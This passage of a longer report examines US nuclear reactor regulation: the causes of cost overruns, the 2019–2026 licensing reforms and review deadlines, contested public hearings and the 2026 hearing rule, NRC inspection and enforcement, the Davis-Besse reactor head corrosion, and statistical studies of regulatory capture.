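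American costs were rising before 1975, so the NRC's own rules cannot explain the whole increase. Regulation in general may still have contributed, because the AEC was also adding requirements in the early 1970s, and plants that had to adapt to new rules after the accident fared worst. The study did not calculate how much of the increase came from safety rules.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, labor productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry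 had expected. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper.

The categories in these findings overlap, so the findings don't establish that regulation was a minor factor, as is sometimes concluded. If welders have to wait for an inspector, the lost time looks like poor productivity. If engineers spend a month documenting a pump to nuclear standards, their pay counts as a soft cost. When a rule changes halfway through construction, the rework may look like bad project management, and a well-managed project with a finished design would probably have handled the change more cheaply.

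Interest makes it even harder to divide the blame. In the example of the $5 billion plant, a five-year delay costs $1.8 billion more at 12 percent interest than at 4 percent. The extra comes from the delay and the interest rate together, so there is no correct way to split it between a regulator and a central bank. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) criticized Lovering and colleagues for using overnight costs, which exclude this effect. Falling demand is also missing from most of the data, because it mainly led utilities to cancel plants, and cost studies mostly cover finished ones.

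More recently, Shangwei Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature* that the cost of building reactors in China fell by about half in the 2000s and then stayed fairly stable. They credited much of this to domestic suppliers and consistent government policy. China's example suggests that a country can require modern safety systems and still build reactors at a stable cost, although China's cheap state financing would be hard to copy.

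Safety rules probably added a lot to the cost of American reactors, especially when the rules changed during construction, but the studies do not show that they were the main cause. A licensing deadline would do little to reduce most of these costs, because they arise after the company has its permit.

### Congress's remedies

Congress tried to speed up licensing without changing the standard of adequate protection. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 required the NRC to publish a schedule for each kind of application and to report to Congress when a safety evaluation was late. It also gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules suited to any type of reactor, since the existing rules were written for large plants cooled by ordinary water.

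The ADVANCE Act of 2024 went further by creating the lower hourly rate for advanced reactors, making it easier for the NRC to recruit and pay specialists, and tightening the reporting requirements. It also required the NRC to put efficiency into its mission statement and to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

The word "unnecessarily" leaves the difficult judgment to the NRC. A requirement that a plant needs for adequate protection is necessary by definition, so the mandate mainly affects how the agency conducts its reviews and how much it requires beyond that minimum. President Trump interpreted the mandate more broadly and ordered the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety in its licensing work.

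### The 18-month deadline and the new rules

The order required a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months of the first required step, and within a year on any application to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC's earlier schedule for a combined license was 36 months. In 2025 the NRC adopted 18 months for new reactors, but it counts only the time from the staff's acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation, which leaves out the initial completeness check and the commissioners' hearing and vote. The agency has put off binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule.

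Fee caps are supposed to enforce the deadlines. Since August 2026, applicants have known in advance the most they will have to pay for a review. But the caps may not put much pressure on the NRC, because annual fees make up whatever the service fees do not cover. Operating plants would presumably pay for any hours beyond the cap.

A deadline could make the staff more willing to reject a weak application early, which would have been better in Oklo's case. It could also discourage them from asking questions that might take six months to answer. The order allows extra time only when the applicant is at fault.

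The NRC issued Part 53, the new rules that Congress wanted, in March 2026, about 21 months early. The rules apply to reactors of any size or type and rely more heavily on risk calculations. The NRC has also proposed Part 57, a simpler route for very small reactors. A design would qualify if it held no more than 10 metric tons of fuel and met a dose criterion of 1 rem at the edge of the site, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*.

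The 553-page licensing proposal of July 2026, which would also set numerical thresholds for accidents, would change almost every stage of a plant's life. The NRC could renew licenses for 40 years at a time instead of 20, and plants could eventually run for 100 years. Applicants could begin some early site work under a more general license while staff reviewed their applications. Nuclear News reported that the agency also wants to write common exemptions into the rules, so that companies with new designs no longer have to request them one by one. A further proposal in September would relax some earthquake requirements according to risk and remove the expiration date from standard design approvals (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

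The NRC normally works on three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years to finish each. In May 2026 it had 33 under way and hoped to finish many in less than two years. Chairman Ho Nieh denied that the agency was rushing and said much of the technical groundwork was more than a decade old. That is true of Part 53, but the argument is less convincing as a defense of a 553-page proposal that the public had only weeks to study.

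### Were reviews already getting faster?

The NRC issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects in 2026. TerraPower is building a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in Wyoming. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, plans a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy plan four gas-cooled reactors, called Long Mott, at a Dow site in Texas.

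| Project | Application | Safety evaluation | Permit | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower | March 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 | About 24 months |
| Clinch River | May 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 16 months |
| Long Mott | March 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 | About 20 months |

Only Clinch River took less than 18 months from application to permit. The NRC reports shorter times because it starts counting later. All three reviews were still much faster than NuScale's, but the comparison makes the NRC look somewhat better than it should, because a construction permit requires less information than a design certification, and each of these projects will need a separate operating license before it can run. Clinch River was also an easier case, because its design builds on one the NRC had already certified and TVA had a permit for the site.

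NRC reviews were speeding up before the president signed his order on May 23, 2025. In November 2024 the NRC approved two test reactors for the developer Kairos Power about 16 months after the company applied, compared with more than two years for its first test reactor. By February 2025 the staff had drafted its safety evaluation for TerraPower's construction permit, nine months after accepting the application, according to Nuclear News' *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). The staff had originally allowed 27 months for the whole evaluation. The NRC approved NuScale's second design in May 2025, two months early, and had completed most of that review by February.

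The order probably added to this momentum. In July 2025 the NRC moved its target for TerraPower's permit from August 2026 to the end of 2025. It issued the permit about three months after the new target, which was still five months before the old one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. X-energy had expected the Long Mott review to take 30 months, but the NRC scheduled it for 18, according to Utility Dive. The entire Clinch River review took place after the order, and the staff finished it four months ahead of an 18-month schedule.

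People involved in the permits credit different causes for the faster reviews. Nieh called the order "the catalyst". The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) credited the new mission in the ADVANCE Act, because the NRC had sped up without major changes to its regulations. TerraPower mentioned its complete application, the NRC staff, the 2019 act and the president's orders. The companies' preparation probably mattered a good deal. X-energy had been talking to the NRC about its design since 2018, whereas Oklo had told the staff little about its final design before applying.

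Nobody can yet say whether the faster reviews were as thorough, because none of these reactors is running. The NRC has also sped up license renewals, partly by replacing full environmental impact statements with shorter assessments, so the public no longer gets a draft to comment on.

Construction of two of the three projects may also be years away. Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and will look at whether the plant is competitive and affordable, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). TVA has not announced a construction date either. When it received the permit, it was still negotiating with its partners over who would pay for the country's first reactor of its kind, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

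## Public hearings and the people who contest licenses

People outside the NRC can challenge an application even when the staff are satisfied with it. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act entitles "any person whose interest may be affected" by a license to ask for a hearing and take part in it as a party. The right dates from 1954, but the NRC has since made it harder to use, and the courts have mostly upheld the agency's authority to do so. A rule in force since December 3, 2026 also sets a deadline for contested hearings.

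### From the notice to the courts

Soon after the staff accept an application for review, the NRC announces it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Until December 2026, outsiders normally had 60 days from the notice to request a hearing. They had to show standing and offer at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific objection to the application.

Much as in court, a person has standing only if the license could harm them and a ruling could prevent that harm. For a new reactor, the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within 50 miles has standing, and an organization can qualify through a member who lives there. The agency could also admit people without standing at its discretion, but the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) found only two cases since 2004 in which a licensing board had done so. In one, the group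 had standing anyway, and in the other, the commissioners reversed the decision.

Most of the argument is about contentions, the specific objections that challengers raise. A contention has to concern something the NRC must decide before it can issue the license, cite facts or expert opinion, and show a "genuine dispute" with the applicant. A general objection that a plant would be dangerous in a flood would fail, but one backed by a hydrologist's calculation that floods could rise two meters higher than the application assumes would have a good chance of being admitted. Contentions generally cannot challenge NRC regulations, so a neighbor cannot use a licensing hearing to argue that the public dose limit is too high.

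The applicant and the NRC staff answer the request, and the petitioner can reply. A licensing board then rules on it. On average, the board has ruled about three and a half months after the contention was filed. It usually consists of a lawyer and two technical experts. Its members work for the NRC but are independent of the staff, who appear before the board as a party and often side with the applicant.

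A petitioner with an admitted contention becomes an intervenor. The parties exchange documents, and some disputes end at that stage because the applicant supplies a missing analysis or the two sides settle. The board hears evidence on the rest, mostly in writing, and the applicant has to prove its case. The board's decision takes effect immediately, even if someone appeals. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision, and has 60 days after their final order to take the case to a federal appeals court.

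None of this applies to the mandatory hearing, which the Act requires for certain licenses, including permits to build power reactors, even when nobody objects. Only the staff and the applicant take part, and the commissioners question them about the review. The NRC simplified these hearings in 2026. It dropped its requirement for specific environmental findings and adopted a policy that emphasizes early public participation, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Exchange Monitor reported in June that a bill in Congress would abolish uncontested hearings. Opponents of a plant would lose little, since they are not parties to the mandatory hearing, but the commissioners would lose a chance to question their staff in public.

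### How the right narrowed

Before 1989, petitioners had to explain the basis of a contention but did not need evidence for it. Once the board admitted the contention, they could demand documents and question witnesses to look for evidence. A 1989 rule required facts or expert opinion at the outset. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that petitioners would have to commit to their contentions before the staff had published its safety and environmental findings. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in 1990. The rule keeps out vague complaints, but also reasonable suspicions from people who cannot afford an expert.

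In 1984, the same court had ruled that the NRC could not exclude the results of emergency drills from licensing hearings if it relied on those results to decide whether to issue a license.

Hearings also became less like trials. The AEC once believed that the Act required formal hearings in every case. In 1983, the NRC began using simpler procedures for radioactive materials licenses because, it later said, formal ones had "all too frequently" led to long and costly cases. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) extended the simpler approach to most reactor cases. Judges now ask most of the questions, and a party that wants to cross-examine a witness has to persuade the board that it is necessary.

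Citizens Awareness Network, an antinuclear group in New England, joined others in challenging the 2004 rule. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld it that December, in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*. The judges relied partly on the NRC's assurance that boards would allow cross-examination whenever they needed it to develop an adequate record.

Cross-examination had once brought out important information. In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held a long hearing on its standards for emergency cooling systems, after opponents raised the subject in several licensing cases. When intervenors questioned them, engineers from the AEC and its laboratories said they doubted the standards were strict enough. The AEC tightened the standards in December 1973. The hearing concerned a rule for all plants rather than a single license, but a carefully prepared written statement can leave out doubts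 like these.

### Who may sue

In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and operates oil and gas wells in the region, asked for a hearing and raised concerns about contamination and endangered species. The licensing board heard two days of argument and found no admissible contention. The commissioners and the appeals court in Washington agreed. Texas never asked for a hearing, though one of its agencies commented on the draft environmental study.

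The NRC issued the license in September 2021. Texas and Fasken then sued in a different appeals court, arguing that the NRC had no legal power to license such a site, and that court canceled the license. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Only a "party aggrieved" may challenge a licensing order, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a person becomes a party only by applying for the license or by successfully intervening. Submitting comments or trying unsuccessfully to intervene is not enough.

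Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Fasken had met the Act's criteria and that the NRC's regulations are stricter than the Act. The majority replied that Fasken could have challenged the regulations in its first appeal but had disputed only how the NRC applied them. It rejected as hollow the complaint that the agency was shutting people out of court, because anyone the NRC turns away can appeal that decision.

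This is a fair answer to Texas, which had not tried to intervene, but it is less reassuring for a group without lawyers. A court reviewing a refusal to let someone intervene considers whether the NRC applied its entry test correctly, and someone who fails that test cannot contest the license itself. Neither Texas nor Fasken had questioned the NRC's legal power during the licensing process, and the Supreme Court did not decide that question.

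### How often challengers succeed

Over the past 20 years, boards have granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings in which someone filed one. A request with ten contentions counts as granted even if the board admits only one. The NRC expects about 15 contested proceedings a year until 2030. It estimates that boards will grant requests in nine of them and hold evidentiary hearings in five. In the other four, the parties or the board would resolve the admitted contentions before a hearing, perhaps because the applicant fixed the problem or the objection turned out to be weak.

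Opponents challenged nearly all the applications for large new reactors. The NRC granted eight combined licenses, and evidentiary hearings on four of them did not prevent approval. But this count leaves out projects that failed earlier, such as a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. A licensing board ruled against it in 2012 because the French company EDF would have owned the whole project, and the Atomic Energy Act barred foreign ownership. The project was already in serious trouble because EDF's American partner had left. In April 2026 the NRC moved to exempt owners from OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy nations that includes France, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*.

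The best-known victory also came from Calvert Cliffs. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, but the AEC told its licensing boards to consider these effects only if someone raised them. Local opponents of the first two reactors sued. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), the appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC had to weigh these effects itself in every case. The AEC issued few licenses for more than a year while it rewrote its procedures. It seems unfair to blame the opponents for this delay, because they were right about the law and the AEC could have complied from the start. The two reactors opened in 1975 and 1977 and are still running.

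In a more recent case, the NRC allowed the two reactors at the Turkey Point plant in Florida to run for 80 years, the first such extension in the country. Environmental groups had argued before the December 2019 decision that the agency was relying on a general environmental study that covered only the first 20-year renewal, from 40 years to 60. The commissioners rejected this argument in 2020. Two years later, after its membership had changed, the commission accepted the argument by two votes to one and restored the licenses' earlier expiration dates, in the early 2030s. The NRC expanded the study and reinstated the longer terms in 2024. The plant ran throughout, and the groups obtained a better study but no change to the reactors.

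Intervenors have won their clearest victories on legal issues and environmental studies rather than engineering, partly because judges can recognize a missed legal duty more easily than a flawed calculation. Cost is probably another reason, since an engineering argument requires an engineer as well as a lawyer.

### Hearings, politics and money

The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), complains of "protracted litigation over issues with limited material impact" on safety or the environment. The direct costs are modest relative to the size of the projects. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, reports the NRC's estimate that all sides together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases. Across 15 proceedings, that is about $4 million each, of which the applicant's share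 appears to be roughly $2 million.

Delay can cost far more, since at 12 percent interest a finished $5 billion plant that stands idle costs its owner $600 million a year. Under the old procedure, hearings on evidence generally began only after the staff had completed their review, and then took at least nine months. With an 18-month review, a contested license would have taken at least 27 months. Opponents caused only part of this delay. The NRC scheduled the hearing last, and it admits that it often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as a party's work on other cases.

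Many hearings do not delay the activity being contested. A plant that applies early enough to renew its license can keep running until the NRC decides. New York State and others fought the renewal of Indian Point, north of New York City, for about a decade, and its reactors ran past the original expiration dates of their licenses. The owner closed them in 2020 and 2021 under a settlement with the state. The NRC can also let many license amendments take effect before a hearing ends if it finds that they pose no significant hazard.

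The two most famous delays involved much more than hearings. The NRC granted the Shoreham plant, on Long Island, a full-power license in April 1989, but by then the owner had already agreed with New York's governor to close it.

It is harder to judge how much the hearings delayed Seabrook, in New Hampshire. Its owners finished the reactor in 1986 but did not receive a full-power license until 1990. Massachusetts, whose border is only a few miles away, refused to take part in evacuation planning and contested the utility's own plan before the licensing boards. New Hampshire law prevented the main owner from charging customers for a plant that was not yet producing power, and the company went bankrupt in January 1988. The hearings account for some of the delay, but the boards would have had much less to decide if Massachusetts had cooperated. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could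 approve a utility's own emergency plan when a state refused to take part, but it did not change the right to a hearing.

### The 2026 rule

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress required the NRC to finish hearings on certain combined licenses within two years of accepting the application. President Trump's 2025 order told the agency to streamline its hearings, which also had to fit within the order's 18-month deadline for new reactors. The NRC proposed new procedures in March 2026 and announced the final rule on October 30. The rule applies to hearings announced on or after December 3. It has three tracks, with the following time limits in days.

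| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A new reactor without an approved design | A license renewal | A small increase in a plant's power |
| Time to request a hearing | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Target for completing the hearing, counted from the notice | 262 | 217 | 147 to 162 |

On the standard track, petitioners have 60 days to file, and the applicant's answer and the petitioner's reply take about another month. The board then has up to 35 days to rule on the request and 135 more to decide any admitted contention. It can extend its deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". Whole proceedings may last longer than the targets in the table. The NRC expects to complete most cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to the agency's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month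 Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

The biggest change is that hearings no longer wait for the staff to finish their review. The board starts the hearing as soon as it admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask for a ruling without a hearing. A hearing that ends nine months into an 18-month review adds no time to the review. The rule also requires the parties to share fewer documents and no longer requires oral hearings by default.

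The objection intervenors raised in 1990 now has more force, because they have to argue about a plant's safety, and may lose, before they can read the staff's conclusions. Early hearings also work poorly when a design is still changing, as NuScale's was during its review, because a board could settle a dispute over a version that the company later abandons. Shorter deadlines are harder on volunteers than on companies that employ nuclear lawyers.

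The March proposal would have gone further by making petitioners present more of their case in the first filing and requiring every organization and local government to hire a lawyer, though individuals could still have represented themselves. Contentions filed after the target date for completing the hearing would have had to meet a stricter test, designed to admit only critical issues. On an 18-month schedule, the staff's safety findings would normally appear well after that date.

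The NRC received 33 different comments on the proposal. Gayed reports that the agency dropped the demand for a fuller first filing and a plan to decide standing in a separate round, and that it added 10 to 20 days to several of the boards' deadlines. The test for admitting a contention did not become stricter.

Chairman Ho Nieh said that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient". The NRC had argued in March that its deadlines gave people enough time to raise disputes, that most relevant documents were already online, and that the schedule left room for a second hearing if important new information appeared. The NRC also has a good legal answer to the main objection. On safety questions, intervenors must challenge the company's application, which they can read from the beginning, rather than the staff's review of it. Environmental questions are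 different because the staff write the environmental study.

Starting early seems sensible for a well-defined dispute, such as whether the applicant used the right flood level. It is riskier for an unfamiliar design, where outsiders may not know what to ask until the staff get more information from the company. Much will depend on how readily the boards accept new contentions later. All sides together are expected to save only $67.4 million over five years, so the case for the rule depends mainly on whether it prevents delay.

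### What outsiders add to an insulated agency

A hearing lets people who live near a plant demand reasons from officials they cannot vote out. It also provides some protection against regulatory capture. The company and the agency's staff may have spent years working on an application together, and an intervenor is often the only party motivated to find their mistakes. At Calvert Cliffs and Turkey Point, outsiders identified legal duties that the agency had concluded it did not have.

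Hearings are less useful for discovering technical problems. The 1989 rule in effect requires intervenors to know about a problem before they can use the hearing to investigate it. Rogovin's report on Three Mile Island harshly criticized the idea that licensing gave the public a forum for resolving safety issues. Hearings have become faster and less formal since then, but intervenors have gained few new ways to obtain information.

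Hearings probably do little for public trust either. People who oppose a plant altogether have to present their opposition as a dispute about a particular calculation, because a board cannot consider whether the community wants the plant. If they lose, they may well feel that nobody heard their real objection.

The two sides also have unequal resources. The NRC estimates that under the old rules a petitioner spent 1,950 hours on an average case, while the applicant and the staff spent 8,075 between them, though the petitioner's figure is a rough guess because the agency has no data on it. Congress has barred the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses. If the aim is to find mistakes that both the staff and the company missed, paying for an independent engineer would probably help more than restoring the old deadlines.

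## Inspection, enforcement and the charge of industry capture

The NRC relies on its inspectors and the owner's reports to know whether a running reactor is safe. Critics who accuse the agency of regulatory capture say it is too easy on owners. Their best-known example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the NRC let the owner postpone a safety shutdown in 2001. The owner then found a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC is also criticized as too cautious to license new reactors, and it is not obvious how both criticisms could be true.

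### How the NRC watches operating plants

At least two NRC employees work as resident inspectors at every operating plant, with offices on the site. The agency normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. NRC inspectors check, among other things, whether valves close, pumps run and electrical equipment can supply power in an emergency (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*, CNN, March 2026). Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect engineering, security and radiation protection.

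Every plant receives a minimum program of "baseline" inspections. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, put it at 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year for a typical site with two reactors. Preparation, reports and extra inspections presumably explain most of the gap between this figure and the 6,800 hours per site that the NRC reported for 2019.

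Since April 2000 the NRC has judged inspection results under the Reactor Oversight Process. Before that, it graded each reactor about once every two years, and many people considered the grades subjective. It now assesses every reactor each quarter in seven areas, from accident prevention to security. It assigns each inspection finding one of four colors. For findings that affect the risk of an accident, the color depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of core damage.

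| Color | Official significance | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a backup pump is broken for 36 days, about a tenth of a year, and that running without it raises the chance of core damage by 5 in 100,000 per year. The added risk is a tenth of that, or 5 in a million, which makes the finding White. Owners also report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC assigns colors to these too.

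The NRC enters the colors in a five-column table called the Action Matrix. In the first column, the owner corrects its own problems and the plant receives only the baseline inspections. More serious results move the plant to columns with extra inspections and more senior NRC involvement, and the last column is for unacceptable performance. Green findings never move a plant, however many it has, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has complained about this. Dozens of small violations could share a cause, such as poor maintenance, that is more dangerous than any of them alone. The group still preferred the process to the old grades, and in *Reactor Oversight Process* it welcomed the NRC's commitment to a stronger response in each successive column.

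### Fines, shutdowns and peer pressure

The NRC can also fine owners. Between 1987 and 1991 it imposed more than one fine a week on nuclear plants, totaling $18.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (1991). Today most violations at power plants lead to a color-coded rating and extra inspections, and the NRC keeps fines mainly for deliberate violations and other special cases.

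A shutdown costs a plant's owner far more than a fine does. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. It later proposed fining the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, and 33 of the 36 licensed operators $500 to $1,000 each, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* recounts. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, which would sell for about $1 million at $40 each. The company's fine was therefore worth little more than a day of one reactor's output, while Peach Bottom stayed closed for about two years.

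The industry also has its own inspectors. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to evaluate each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

The companies have good reason to care about each other's plants. An accident at one could turn the public against all of them, and federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation if damages exceed the plant's own insurance. They also insure one another's property. Devanney, who writes a newsletter critical of nuclear regulation, argues that INPO cares only about safety culture because its job is to prevent an enormous claim. One of his readers recalled that INPO got a couple of chief executives fired by threatening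 to withdraw the certification their insurance depended on. That recollection is weak evidence, but something similar happened at Peach Bottom, where the company's two top executives left soon after INPO's president sharply criticized its management early in 1988.

An experienced operator may notice bad habits that a government inspector would miss, and INPO does not have to prove a violation before it criticizes a company. But outsiders cannot check its work, and evaluators who come from the industry are likely to share its mistaken assumptions.

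### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

A mistaken assumption of this kind contributed to the damage at Davis-Besse. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, and the control rods enter the vessel through nozzles in its lid, or head. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and leave concentrated acid on the steel. In 1993 the industry concluded that workers would notice such a leak before the acid did much damage, and the NRC agreed, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

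In early 2001 another plant found cracks running around its nozzles. A crack like this can break a nozzle off and open a hole in the cooling system. On August 3 the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

The NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse and sent it to the commissioners for information on November 21. Eight days later, the director of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let the plant run until February 16 if the company took extra precautions, such as assigning an additional operator to the control room.

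Workers found the hole after the plant shut down. Acid had eaten through the 165 millimeters of carbon steel in one part of the head, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That left only a stainless steel lining about 6 millimeters thick to hold back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure while the reactor ran. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year, 60 times its yearly limit.

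Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, investigated the decision to delay the shutdown and reported in December 2002 that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Bell pointed out that this fitted one of the NRC's official goals, to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, but conflicted with the purpose of the August request. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when the lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. The director of reactor regulation told Bell's investigators that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it, but Bell found no other staff who shared this concern.

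The commissioners rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), replying as chairman, called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. The expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the reactor until February posed no significant safety concern, and the NRC considered the owner's costs only once safety was assured. The August request had expressly allowed owners to justify a later date. The nozzle cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion. The commissioners said they would have ordered a shutdown if the company had not justified the delay. They accepted only part of the fifth finding, that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the extra precautions.

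The commissioners were right that the later discovery of corrosion in the head is not a fair reason to blame the staff for the delay. But their defense relied on the staff's calculations about the nozzles, and the inspection was meant to check such calculations against the actual condition of the head. The staff also depended on information from FirstEnergy, some of it false. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past December. It paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution, on top of a $5.45 million fine from the NRC. The two-year shutdown cost it about $600 million.

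The NRC had also missed an earlier chance to discover the corrosion, when Davis-Besse refueled in April 2000 and rust-colored deposits were visible on the head. After a second investigation, the staff's response called the agency's work during that refueling an "institutional failure", according to Bell (2004) in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed on the staff's behalf that the NRC should improve its ability to spot such problems. An internal task force had already made 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency trained inspectors to look for leaks and corrosion, and changed its reviews to notice sooner when an owner was not putting safety first.

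Davis-Besse is good evidence that the NRC was too lenient, but weaker evidence that the industry controlled it. Bell traced the concern for FirstEnergy's costs to a published agency goal, and the company had to deceive the staff to get its way. Some other accusations come closer to describing capture. For example, POGO cited a 1993 inspector general's report in which NRC inspectors described pressure not to find violations.

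### Attempts to measure capture

A plant with few recorded violations may be safe, or it may have a lenient inspector. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to distinguish these cases using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. His statistical models treated the number of recorded violations as depending on both how often the plant broke the rules and how likely the inspector was to notice. If two inspectors visit the same plants and one records six violations per visit while the other records three, the plants cannot be the reason for the difference. Feinstein used the models to estimate how detection rates varied among inspectors and to test whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants.

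His work shows why raw counts of violations are a poor measure of safety or leniency. In a more recent example, King reports that the NRC's regions differed in how many Green findings they recorded, most of all in 2013, and that new guidance and training later brought them closer together.

Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, tested whether companies' political spending affects NRC inspections. They argued that this spending shows regulators that a company is willing to fight their decisions, for example by complaining to Congress. They predicted that regulators would monitor big spenders less, even though these companies followed the rules less closely, and that companies whose problems had become public would spend less. They compared NRC inspections of 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies, and found strong evidence for the first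 prediction and qualified support for the second.

This is the most direct statistical evidence of industry influence on the NRC. It suggests that the agency gave way to certain companies, which is a narrower charge than capture of the whole agency. With only 63 plants, it is hard to rule out that the result reflects some other difference between companies that spend a lot on politics and those that don't.

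Uneven inspection can also have causes unrelated to industry influence. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the NRC tended to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. The likely reason is that experienced inspectors prefer not to live far away. Doubling an inspector's experience was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the plant staff's emergency training scores. The effect is small, but an earlier version of the study also found more safety incidents at distant plants.

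Capture would matter most if owners gained by neglecting safety. When states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only by selling power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. If, for example, unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the reactors that were sold and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2 a year.

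Hausman found fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions after the sales, and lower radiation doses for workers, although the estimates were imprecise. The reactors also produced more electricity. She argued that because an idle reactor earns nothing, the new owners had a strong incentive to avoid faults that could close it. She stressed that this incentive depends on a regulator able to shut down unsafe plants, and might not hold for a plant close to retirement.

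The result has not held up very well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their points in a published comment the same year. Neither analysis found that private ownership made plants less safe.

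The NRC can also be judged by whether its strictness improved safety. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that reactors that had waited longer for an operating license later reported fewer minor safety incidents, after adjusting for their technology and age. A 1 percent longer wait was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reports. The average wait rose from 21 months for reactors licensed before the 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling to 46 months for those under review at the time. An increase of that size would be associated with about 27 percent fewer reports. Benson warns that his methods cannot prove the longer reviews were the cause.

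### People who change sides

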